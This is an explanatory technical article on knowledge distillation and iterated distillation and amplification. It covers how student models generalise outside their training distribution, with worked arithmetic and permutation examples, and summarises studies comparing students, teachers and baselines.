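# How models trained by distillation and amplification generalise beyond their training distribution

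## Teachers, students and what counts as outside the training distribution

In knowledge distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another system, the teacher. Engineers have mostly used this technique to get a small model that behaves much like a large one. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a developer strengthens a model by adding help, such as several copies working together or time to search, and trains a new student to imitate the stronger system. The developer then repeats the process, starting from the new student. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed IDA for tasks too large for one person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a big computer network.

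Much of what such a student learns comes from answers that no person has checked, so it matters how the student behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. Two similar-sounding claims need different evidence: that the method extends the range of problems for which training answers exist, and that the finished student is reliable on inputs unlike anything it trained on. A method could extend that range as claimed without making the student any more reliable on such inputs.

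### Distillation and its loss

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. It starts from the fact that a trained image classifier assigns a probability to every class, and that the small probabilities on the wrong classes carry information that the label alone does not. For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot.

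The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, write it in a form that amounts to this:

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(y, s) + λ · KL(t ‖ s)

Here y is the correct label, s is the student's probability distribution over the possible answers, and t is the teacher's. CE, the cross-entropy, is −log s(y). It is near zero when the student gives the correct label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers a of t(a) · log(t(a)/s(a)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitating the teacher counts relative to matching the labels. A language model produces one such distribution for each next token (a word or piece of a word), so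 the KL term applies at every token.

In an invented example, the label is "BMW" and the teacher gives probabilities of 0.90 to BMW, 0.09 to truck and 0.01 to carrot. One student matches these exactly, and another gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The cross-entropy with the label is 0.105 for both because it depends only on the probability given to BMW. The second term, the divergence from the teacher, is zero for the exact match and 0.037 for the other student, so only this term trains that student to rank trucks above carrots.

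Hinton and colleagues trained the student using cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. Later work writes a KL term instead, which makes no difference to the student, because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student's parameters don't affect (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Hinton and colleagues also softened both distributions during training by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a "temperature" above 1. Without this, a confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the loss.

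Training minimises the average of this loss over a particular set of inputs, and the formula includes no other inputs. Two students with equal loss can therefore disagree on any input outside the set. Standard distillation trains a student once on the outputs of a fixed teacher (usually a larger model) over a fixed set of inputs.

A model that writes text takes the text so far as part of its input. A student trained only on the teacher's answers always continues the teacher's sentences during training, but in use it must continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to a half-finished answer unlike any it trained on. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a small error rate ε on the expert's own steps can produce extra error that grows like εT² over T steps, so doubling the length can quadruple it. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher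 score text that the student generated. Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student under different conditions, often by showing the teacher privileged context, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have in use.

### Amplification and one round of IDA

Amplification turns a model into a stronger system by giving it copies of itself, more computation, search, voting or extra information. That system is an amplified teacher when the next student learns from it.

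Suppose a model answers small travel questions well (what a train costs, when the last bus leaves, whether a hostel has beds) and large ones badly. Someone wants to know whether four friends can get to a music festival and home by Monday morning for under £300. In the amplification step, she puts the small questions to several copies of the model, adds up the fares, notices that the last bus leaves before the final concert ends, and settles on an answer. In the distillation step, a new student model trains on many such large questions and their final answers, and learns to answer large questions directly, without the list of small ones. These two steps make one round. In the next round, she can treat a whole festival trip as a small question when planning a summer tour.

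The answers in this training set are pseudo-labels, which are labels produced by a model instead of a trusted source. If one of the copies quoted last year's fare, the new student learns that mistake too.

Several related methods share this pattern and differ mainly in what makes the teacher stronger:

- Copies of the model answer parts of a question and a person or program combines them, as in the travel example and in the scheme of Christiano and colleagues.
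- Search strengthens the teacher in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It picks each move after 1,600 steps of look-ahead, and its network learns to predict the move that the search will choose, as Christiano (2017) explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.
- Voting keeps the answers on which several attempts agree. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used it to filter a model's own answers before training on them.
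- Extra context gives the teacher a solution, a demonstration or feedback that the student never sees.

Every game of Go ends with a winner, however poor the moves, so the training signal comes from outside the model. Many other tasks lack such a signal. Christiano and colleagues name the lack of an external objective as the key difference between their scheme and expert iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero. In their scheme, the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits the question and combines the parts.

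### The labelled range and the training distribution

Addition illustrates the two claims. Suppose a dataset holds correct answers for sums of numbers up to 5 digits long. Those sums are the labelled range, meaning the inputs for which the original supervisor (a person, a dataset or a program) can supply correct answers unaided. A first student learns them. An amplified teacher then splits each sum of 10-digit numbers into two sums of 5-digit numbers, gives each to a copy of the student, and joins the results, carrying the one where necessary. The next student learns to add 10-digit numbers without splitting them, and another round doubles the length to 20 digits.

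The training distribution includes every input the student trained on, regardless of who or what supplied the answer, so it now covers sums of up to 20 digits. A test on 40-digit sums is out-of-distribution (OOD) because its inputs come from a different distribution.

| Length of the sum | Source of the training answer | What a correct answer from the student is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 digits | The dataset | Ordinary learning from labels |
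| 6 to 20 digits | Amplified teachers | Training has reached past the available labels |
| 40 digits | None | The student generalises outside its training distribution |

A real experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the lower two rows. Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer (the standard neural network for text) on correct sums of 1 to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round the model labelled sums one digit longer and then trained on its own answers, until it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. They describe such results as reaching far beyond the "initial" training distribution. The word "initial" matters because by the time the model meets a 100-digit sum, it has trained on its own answers to sums nearly as long. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training can extend a model's ability well beyond the sums it was given correct answers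 for. It is evidence of OOD generalisation only in small steps, since in each round the model has to correctly answer sums just one digit longer than any it has trained on.

The labelled range is also artificial in experiments of this kind. Any computer can add 40-digit numbers, but the researchers withhold the answers during training and use them for marking. Christiano and colleagues likewise chose toy problems with computable answers so that they could measure performance easily. The policy and security problems that motivated their scheme have no answer key, so nobody could fill in the lower rows of such a table by direct measurement.

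An IDA student can also face questions outside its training distribution before deployment. The amplified teacher is only as good as the copies' answers to its subquestions, so Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to cover every subquestion that comes up as well as the questions of real interest. If the teacher split a 20-digit sum into pieces of 12 and 8 digits, one copy would get a sum longer than the 10 digits it had learned, and any mistake would pass into the next student's training data.

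A teacher and its student may have different training distributions. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher on all ten digits, then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The 3s in the test set were therefore out of distribution for the student but not for the teacher. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 correctly.

The line is harder to draw for large language models, because developers first train them on enormous collections of text (pretraining) and only later on narrower data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, treat the pretraining data, the later training data and the test data as three distributions, and note that outsiders often cannot tell whether a test item was in the pretraining data. Kannangara and Dutta adopt a strict definition, under which OOD data must differ from the data at every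 stage of training. Researchers who distil a pretrained model can usually confirm this only for the distillation stage. One solution is to train a model from scratch on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a corpus of stories written by GPT-4 and so practically free of typos. A model trained only on that corpus has seen essentially no misspellings, and the researchers could then add typos to any share of the words they chose.

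### Four kinds of shift

New wording or a new domain changes the language, style or subject matter of the input but not the task. For example, in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students on mathematics problems in English and tested them on problems in Chinese. When problems are longer or harder, each step may be familiar, but there are more steps and an early mistake spoils the rest. Examples include the 40-digit sums and the problems that Li and colleagues took from a benchmark that chains questions so that each answer feeds into the next question.

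A new kind of task changes what a right answer looks like, as when a student trained on equations has to write a program. Li and colleagues call mathematics, code and science "domains", while Hupkes and colleagues reserve that word for differences of topic and style and treat generalisation across tasks as a separate category. The usage of Hupkes and colleagues is clearer for comparing studies, and under it, moving from mathematics to code counts as a new kind of task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a similar division into task, length and format.

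The remaining kind is inputs chosen by an adversary. The adversary looks for inputs on which the model fails, so average accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how the model will perform. Jailbreak prompts, written to get a model past its safety training, are the familiar example, and *At the Edge of Understanding* treats them as OOD inputs.

Success on one distribution shift is weak evidence of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 32 to 128 examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested each model on seven other datasets. One model, OPT 30B, scored 86.0% on the MNLI dataset but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also checked whether a model that did better on one out-of-distribution (OOD) test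 than its in-distribution score predicted also did better than predicted on the others. The relationship was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the pattern differed between models. The study did not involve distillation and covered only one task, but its results are reason enough to distrust a claim of "OOD robustness" that rests on a single test set.

### Three comparisons

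A student's out-of-distribution accuracy means little without a baseline. Researchers compare the student with its teacher, with a student trained by standard distillation, or with a model trained without a teacher, and their conclusions can depend on which baseline they choose.

Hinton and colleagues made two of these comparisons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The large teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft probabilities. The gap between the small network's two results may partly be due to its having no protection against overfitting when trained alone. The test set was in-distribution.

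Invented figures for the addition example show how much the verdicts can differ when the test is OOD. The standard distillation student learned from a fixed teacher's answers to sums of up to 5 digits.

| System | Longest sums in training | Accuracy at 20 digits | Accuracy at 40 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified teacher | 10 digits (its copies) | 95% | 90% |
| Student of IDA | 20 digits | 93% | 50% |
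| Student of standard distillation | 5 digits | 20% | 5% |
| Model trained without a teacher, on correct labels | 20 digits | 97% | 58% |

At 40 digits, the IDA student scores 45 points higher than the student trained by standard distillation, 40 points lower than its own teacher, and 8 points lower than the label-trained model. The teacher does better than the IDA student because it splits a 40-digit sum into four 10-digit pieces, a length its copies handle well, while the student has to do the whole sum at once.

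The 45-point win is weak evidence that IDA improves generalisation, because the two students trained on sums of different lengths. A 40-digit sum is twice as long as anything the IDA student saw in training, but eight times as long as anything its rival saw. If the rival had also trained on 20-digit sums, with answers from a fixed and larger teacher, and had then scored 52% at 40 digits, the advantage would disappear. IDA would still be useful for producing training answers where none had existed, but it would not have improved generalisation itself. Testing whether it does requires training both students on the same inputs.

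How hard the model without a teacher is to beat depends on its labels. It would probably do badly if it were trained only on correct answers for 5-digit sums. Training it on correct answers for sums of up to 20 digits gives it the labels that IDA is meant to do without. Christiano and colleagues used a baseline of this harder kind, supervised learning from the true answers, in their experiments.

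Closely matching the teacher does not guarantee quality either. Li and colleagues distilled a small model from JustRL-1.5B, a teacher that was good at mathematics but worse than the student at science. After training, the student scored lower on a set of science questions than it had before, whether the training prompts came from mathematics or from science.

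## The iterated amplification algorithm and its first test

The paper in which Christiano and colleagues proposed IDA also reports its first experiment, on five puzzles about permutations, graphs and similar objects.

### Overseer, student and predictor

The overseer, H, can break a question into smaller ones and combine the answers. The researchers eventually want a human expert in this role, but in the experiment H was a hand-written program. H works with several copies of the student, X, and together they form the amplified teacher, written Amplify^H(X).

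To answer a question Q, H first writes a subquestion Q1, and a copy of X returns an answer A1. H reads A1 before writing Q2, so later subquestions can depend on earlier answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer A.

If H were a person, consulting H on every training question would be impractical. The researchers therefore train a second model, H', to predict what H will do next. H' only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, so it should need much less data than a model that learns to solve whole problems.

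Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. Draw a question, answer it with Amplify^H(X), and save a transcript of every subquestion and answer.
2. Train H' to predict H's decisions in those transcripts.
3. Draw more questions, answer them with H' in place of H, and save each question with its final answer.
4. Train X on the saved pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

X never trains on the subquestions and steps that led to a particular answer. The first process has to continue throughout training because H' must predict how H reacts to X's answers, and those answers change as X improves.

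Because the processes run in parallel, the experiment has no separate rounds, and the teacher changes whenever X does. To keep the targets steadier, the third process uses a slowly changing copy of X whose weights are a running average over about 1,000 training batches. Deep Q-learning, which also trains a network on targets computed from its own outputs, uses a similar copy. Early experiments suggested that the averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

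X starts with random answers, so at first H gets no useful help. H can still answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns those answers. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn.

### A thirteenth power by hand

A permutation σ shuffles a set of items, and σ(x) is the item that x goes to. The first puzzle asks where x ends up after k shuffles, written σ^k(x). H can look up a single shuffle, σ(x), and always gets the correct answer. The researchers call this a primitive question. For everything else, H has two rules:

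σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Take an invented permutation of eight numbers that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while 3, 8 and 6 form a loop of their own. The question is σ^13(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, the second rule gives σ^13(1) = σ(σ^6(σ^6(1))), and the teacher works outwards from the middle:

- H asks X for σ^6(1), and X answers 4.
- H asks X for σ^6(4), and X answers 7.
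- H looks up σ(7), which is 2, and gives 2 as the final answer.

X can answer the σ^6 questions because it has trained on them too. Their targets came from the first rule, σ^6(x) = σ^3(σ^3(x)). For σ^6(1), X supplied σ^3(1) = 2 and then σ^3(2) = 4. H can find the σ^3 targets without X. For σ^3(1), it uses three lookups: 1 to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 to 2.

Expanding the whole tree for σ^13(1) would take thirteen lookups, as many as shuffling thirteen times. In training, the teacher expands only one level and relies on X for the rest. The finished student gives the answer, 2, directly, without asking subquestions. It may have learned a completely different way of solving the problem. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because working through separate pieces is often less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

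Had X wrongly answered 7 to the first subquestion, H would have ended with 5, and X would have trained on that.

### The five tasks and the curriculum

Every question comes with a context, such as the permutation or a list of a graph's connections. X reads the whole context, but H only looks up individual facts. A person could therefore oversee a task with far more background material than anyone could read.

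| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x go after k shuffles, for k from 2 to 63? | Two half-powers, plus one lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern with blanks? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
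| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Find the first stop on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The last two splits are simplified here. In shortest path, H cannot work out the best first stop alone. It takes X's suggestion, gets an alternative from X or picks a random neighbour of x, checks that both are one step away, and asks X for distances to choose between them. The result may still be wrong, but the method only needs it to be better on average than X's unaided suggestion. In the distance question, if X's suggestions fail the checks, H can return a question mark, meaning that the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

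Each task has a size N, which in permutation powering is the number of items. Training began at N = 8, and the maximum size rose whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified teacher's answers, excluding the question marks. The curriculum therefore never used the true answers. Half of the training questions had the current maximum size, and the rest were a mixture of sizes down to 8. The maximum eventually reached 64.

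This curriculum is separate from amplification, because splitting σ^13 into two σ^6 questions leaves the permutation just as large. The researchers also had to increase the size gradually for the supervised baseline, because even a model with correct labels took too long to learn otherwise.

### Results

The student model trained by amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with the supervised baseline, which had the true answers. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the goal as matching supervised learning while using less information, not surpassing it.

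Iterated amplification needed the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H shown in the table, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These numbers count different things, since in each call H decides how to split a question or combine answers, while a label gives a finished solution. X also trained on a huge number of questions, but H' and the copies of X answered them. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because predicting a person's decisions might require a good language model.

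Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. The system ran X and H' three to ten times each to produce an answer, then trained X on that answer about ten times before discarding it.

For permutation powering, the researchers also plotted accuracy by recursion depth, the number of times H's rules must halve the power before only lookups remain. Squares and cubes have depth 1, and powers from 32 to 63 have depth 5. The teacher quickly reached almost perfect accuracy at depth 1, since it needed no help from the student. At every depth the student was less accurate than its teacher. The teacher at the next depth was slightly less accurate than that student, because it needed several correct answers from the student to produce one of its own.

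### What the test set measured

The held-out test set contained new problems of sizes seen in training. A third had size 64, a third had size 8, and the rest were spread evenly between. The permutations were almost certainly new to X, since 64 items have about 10^89 possible orders. X had therefore learned a general way to answer such questions rather than memorising them. But the test was in-distribution, because the new permutations came from the same random process as the training ones.

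The labelled range did grow, from the squares and cubes that H can answer unaided to the powers up to 63 that X learned. All of these powers were in the training distribution by then, with pseudo-labels from the amplified teacher. A test of OOD generalisation could have asked for the 100th power, which takes seven binary digits to write, while no power in training took more than six. A test on permutations of 100 items would have needed a different input format, because the researchers wrote each item as a pair of symbols chosen from eight, which gives only 64 different items.

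Each time the curriculum raised the maximum problem size, X's accuracy at the new maximum dropped and then recovered with training. This is close to an OOD measurement, and it suggests that X did not fully generalise to the larger size at first. However, larger problems may be harder in themselves, so the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. The experiment also didn't include a standard distillation student for comparison, so it cannot show whether amplification gives better generalisation than an ordinary teacher would.

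### Why training must cover the subquestions

Suppose a developer cares only about powers from 32 to 63 and trains only on those. To find σ^45(x), H asks X for σ^22 twice. X has never been trained on σ^22, so it guesses, and with 64 items a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. H combines the two guesses and gives X the result as the answer to σ^45. X never trains on the correct answers for squares and cubes, which would have started the learning process.

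Training must therefore also cover H's subquestions, and each must come up often enough for X to learn it. Christiano and colleagues first chose the number of binary digits in k, giving each of the five possible lengths an equal chance, so 20% of questions were about squares or cubes. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, that share would have been only about 3%.

In the toy tasks, the researchers could list the subquestions in advance. In their example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, a question about cost leads to questions about similar projects elsewhere, the cost of disruption during construction and the interest rate on debt. A developer who had collected questions about transport systems would probably have none about interest rates. The researchers leave it to the system's designer to build a suitable training distribution.

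This requirement means that training does not rely on out-of-distribution generalisation, because X answers only familiar subquestions while producing labels. That would be hard to guarantee with a human overseer who splits questions in unpredictable ways. The experiment could not test this problem because its overseer was a program with a few fixed rules.

### Proposed tests of generalisation

In July 2019, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller proposed three projects in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* to test what the first experiment had left out. They were not carrying out the projects themselves and hoped others would. Stuhlmüller worked at Ought, a research non-profit that studied how to break up open-ended questions.

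The first project concerns school mathematics. For example, if a function f is defined in terms of another function g, a model could find the derivative of f at 1 by writing f as a polynomial, differentiating it, and then substituting 1. A dataset by Saxton and colleagues has one test set with quantities in the training range and another with quantities outside it. The best supervised model in their paper, a 30-million-parameter transformer, scored 76% on the first and 50% on the second.

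Evans and colleagues suggest comparing that supervised baseline with a student trained by IDA, both with and without the ability to split problems at test time. They expect splitting to help with larger numbers and longer problems. This prediction is about the amplified system, and they leave open how well the student would do in a single attempt.

Evans and colleagues' second project gives a reason to doubt that the student would do as well. It would train a model on the internal steps of computer programs, such as sorting routines, and then distil those programs so that the model answers in one step. They expect distillation to introduce errors, usually larger outside the training distribution, and warn that these would cause trouble both during later training and in use. They cite a system by Cai, Shin and Song (2017) that learned simple programs and generalised perfectly to larger inputs.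 That system still used recursion when it was run, so each call stayed short however long the input was. An IDA student does not keep the recursion, so this reason to expect success on longer problems does not apply to it.

A student model may be unable to learn some procedures in a form that gives the answer in one step. Evans and colleagues give the example of a small neural network, which can't learn to multiply large integers in one step even from correct labels, so labels from an amplified teacher won't help. More generally, a tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no student can be expected to compress every such tree into a single step.

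The third project would let the system choose between the quick student and the slower amplified version. If the student's confidence matched its accuracy, the system could identify questions on which distillation had probably failed and split them up rather than use the student's answers. But a student that was confidently wrong outside its training distribution would not trigger the slower method.

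### Later work with language models

When Evans and colleagues wrote their proposals, they knew of only one paper that had implemented IDA, the 2018 paper, and of no published research aimed at natural-language tasks. A forum post, *Usable implementation of IDA available*, later announced a version of the original code that runs with almost no setup. Still, nobody appears to have published a faithful repeat of the experiment with a language model, in which an overseer splits questions into parts, copies of the student answer the parts, and the student trains on the results over many rounds.

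Several projects tried the amplification step. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split complicated factual questions, search Google for each part and combine the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched human ones 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that training language models to split tasks might work.

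Ought's experiments with people also showed how much work a full tree of subquestions can take. Participants judged answers about a text they could not read in full by asking subquestions, whose answers other participants judged in the same way. One extreme case ran for more than two months and involved 22 people and 195 assignments without reaching an answer. Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

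EleutherAI, an open research group, tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-3, on nested arithmetic. With ten worked examples in the prompt, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% at one level of nesting and from 2% to 17% at three. Adding blank space to the prompt, which gave the model comparable extra computation without the steps, did not help. On a harder task, in which each question branched into several others, accuracy with the questions split up fell from 22% at one level to 0.9% at three. Amplification beat direct answers at every level in both tasks, but a student model trained on the three-level results would have learned mostly from wrong labels.

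In the more practical approach of *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people repeatedly inspected and fixed how a language model split questions about scientific papers. The method that worked best on the original questions also worked best on a different set, which the paper treats as evidence that the splitting itself carries over somewhat to a new domain. The paper leaves distillation to future work.

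*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, by Han, Babuschkin and colleagues at OpenAI, combined amplification and distillation. A model first translated a few sentences without examples. It then translated a larger set with its earlier translations as examples in the prompt, and was trained on the results in the distillation step. The examples made the model a stronger teacher without an overseer to split the problem.

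Later work uses the name more loosely. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for models that use software tools, but its main training data comes from a separate DeepSeek model, so that stage is closer to standard distillation.

According to *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company Deep Cogito has its models think for longer, check answers or sample several responses, and then trains them on their own improved outputs. The company reports that its 70-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.3 model of the same size on standard benchmarks, and it presents this as evidence that IDA works better than distillation from a larger model. However, the two companies' training differed in many other ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of IDA.

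A follow-up, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), describes one apparent case of generalisation, in which the models learned to reason step by step about images although the company's training data contained only text. However, the starting model could already process images, and Deep Cogito had not run any visual benchmarks. Its published example is a comparison of a duck and a lion.

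## How standard distillation performs under distribution shift

To show that IDA improves generalisation, researchers must compare it with standard distillation on inputs that neither student trained on. Published results for standard distillation on such inputs appear to conflict. Some researchers find that students lose much of their teachers' robustness, and others find that distillation helps most on unfamiliar text.

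### Shortcuts in the training data

Kannangara and Dutta report that the performance gap between teacher and student becomes much larger on out-of-distribution data. Their results tables list only students, so the size of that gap is unclear, but they show that a student's own score can fall sharply. One question-answering student was scored by F1, which measures how closely the words of its answers match the correct ones, out of 100. It scored 70.6 on SQuAD v2, the dataset it trained on, and 28.2 on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia articles. The drop depends heavily on the task. A student that judged whether reviews were positive scored 92.7% on film reviews and 91.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, after training only on the former.

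One of two proposed explanations for the student's poor performance under distribution shift is that the distillation data contains spurious cues. In natural language inference, a sentence often follows from another that contains the same words, so a student can score well by looking for shared words. This fails on a pair such as "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". On HANS, a test set with many such pairs, the student scored 52.3%, barely better than guessing.

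The other is that standard distillation trains the student to copy the teacher equally closely on every example, even when the teacher's answer came from a shortcut rather than the meaning of the text.

Their remedy, invariance-weighted distillation, checks whether the teacher's answer survives a change of wording:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each training example in several ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged.
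2. The teacher answers every version, and D is the average disagreement between pairs of its answers.
3. The example gets a weight w = exp(−D/τ), where τ is usually 1. A teacher that always gives the same answer has D = 0 and w = 1, while D = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.61.
4. The student trains on all the versions, with the KL term of the loss multiplied by w (after rescaling so that the weights in each batch average 1).

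The weight does not affect the cross-entropy term, so the student relies more on the correct label when the teacher is uncertain. An IDA student cannot do this beyond the labelled range, where the teacher's answer is the only one available.

Kannangara and Dutta tested DeBERTa models, which label text, and Qwen2.5 models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter student learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Their method beat all the other distillation methods on 15 of 16 out-of-distribution tests. On average, it scored 4.34 points higher than standard distillation in language inference and 14.94 points higher in question answering. The table gives the students' scores for those two tasks, including scores for students trained on the rewrites without the weights.

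| Test | DeBERTa, standard | DeBERTa, rewrites only | DeBERTa, rewrites and weights | Qwen, standard | Qwen, rewrites only | Qwen, rewrites and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| HANS (OOD) | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| SNLI (OOD) | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.6 |
| SQuAD v2 (in-distribution) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
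| NewsQA (OOD) | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Natural Questions (OOD) | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

In question answering, the rewrites account for about 14.5 of the 14.94 points of improvement, and the weights for the rest. The weights matter more in language inference, where they add about 1.7 of the 4.34 points. Some of the 15 wins are tiny. On Yelp reviews, the DeBERTa student scored 91.42% with the new method and 91.39% with standard distillation, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds.

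Some rewrites also resemble the tests. One rule turns a film review into a product review, and one of the OOD tests consists of customers' product reviews. Another reduces the word overlap that HANS exploits. Part of the gain therefore comes from moving the training distribution closer to the test data. This shift may also be why scores on SQuAD v2 itself fell by about 19 points for DeBERTa and 27 for Qwen. Kannangara and Dutta suspect that the rewritten data had drifted away from the original dataset.

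They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the weights reduce the influence of spurious cues on the student's updates. One assumption is that the teacher's spurious errors average out to zero across the rewrites. This assumption fails when no rewrite disturbs a shortcut. The teacher then gives the same wrong answer every time, so D is zero and the example keeps its full weight.

### Students with and without a teacher

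Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about distillation. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The student learned from both the text and one of 24 teachers, which had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The baseline was the same student trained on the same text, in the same order, without a teacher.

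They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The OOD tests used 11 other collections, including computer code, legal judgments and biomedical questions. Distillation lowered perplexity by up to 8.9% on these, compared with at most 4.3% on new text from FineWeb-Edu.

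In seven of the tabulated teacher–student pairings, distillation improved results on out-of-distribution (OOD) text but worsened them in domain. For example, a student with 8 billion parameters, trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, did 1.9% worse in domain than the same student without a teacher, but 3.4% better on OOD text.

These results are compatible with a large gap between student and teacher, because Lu and Liu compare the student with a model that had no teacher, while Kannangara and Dutta compare it with the teacher. The pairing with the 8.9% gain shows both comparisons at once:

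| Model | In-domain perplexity | OOD perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Distilled student | about 11.7 | about 14.3 |
| Teacher (8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) | 8.1 | 10.6 |

The middle row applies the reported percentage gains to the row above. The OOD figure is rough because Lu and Liu averaged the percentages over the 11 collections, but the distilled student is still clearly better than the student without a teacher and far behind the teacher. It trails the teacher by about the same amount in both columns, so the gap does not always widen on OOD data. Kannangara and Dutta did not include a student trained only on correct labels, so we cannot tell from their results whether distillation made their students less robust than ordinary training would have.

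Lu and Liu also found that a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random seed, improved the student's OOD perplexity by 3.5%. Researchers who saw a gain of this size in an IDA experiment would need to test an unamplified teacher before attributing it to amplification. Between 100 and 300 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter teacher's own OOD perplexity kept improving, but the gain it gave the student fell from 8.9% to 7.2%. Repeatedly strengthening the teacher, as IDA does, may therefore not keep improving the student.

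Distillation may help mainly by making training faster. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) studies generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. It assumes an ideal teacher that receives every feature of the input and a student that receives only some, and proves that the student ends up with the same parameters whether it learns from the teacher or from the labels. The teacher only reduces the noise during training. For example, if 70% of inputs of some kind have the label 1, a student trained on labels receives a mixture of ones and zeros, while a distilled student receives 0.7 every time. This advantage disappears when labels are nearly certain.

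Two models with identical parameters give identical answers to every input, including OOD ones, so in the setting Xie and colleagues studied, distillation cannot change OOD performance once training is complete. Lu and Liu's results partly fit this account. Without a teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an OOD perplexity of 14.5 after 80 billion tokens and 13.9 after 100 billion. The distilled student reached 14.3 after 50 billion, which looks much like the effect of longer training. But faster training alone does not explain why some students improved on OOD text while getting worse in domain. The theorem does not cover these cases because each teacher was smaller than the student or had trained on less text, and so was far from ideal.

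### How closely students match their teachers

Researchers have found that students often fail to copy their teachers even on ordinary test data. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, or how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, from accuracy on new in-distribution data. Its simplest measure of fidelity is the share of test inputs on which both models give the same top answer.

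A small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits reached about 85% accuracy. It was then distilled into a second network with the same architecture, using a much larger set of images. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of the test inputs, including some that the teacher got wrong.

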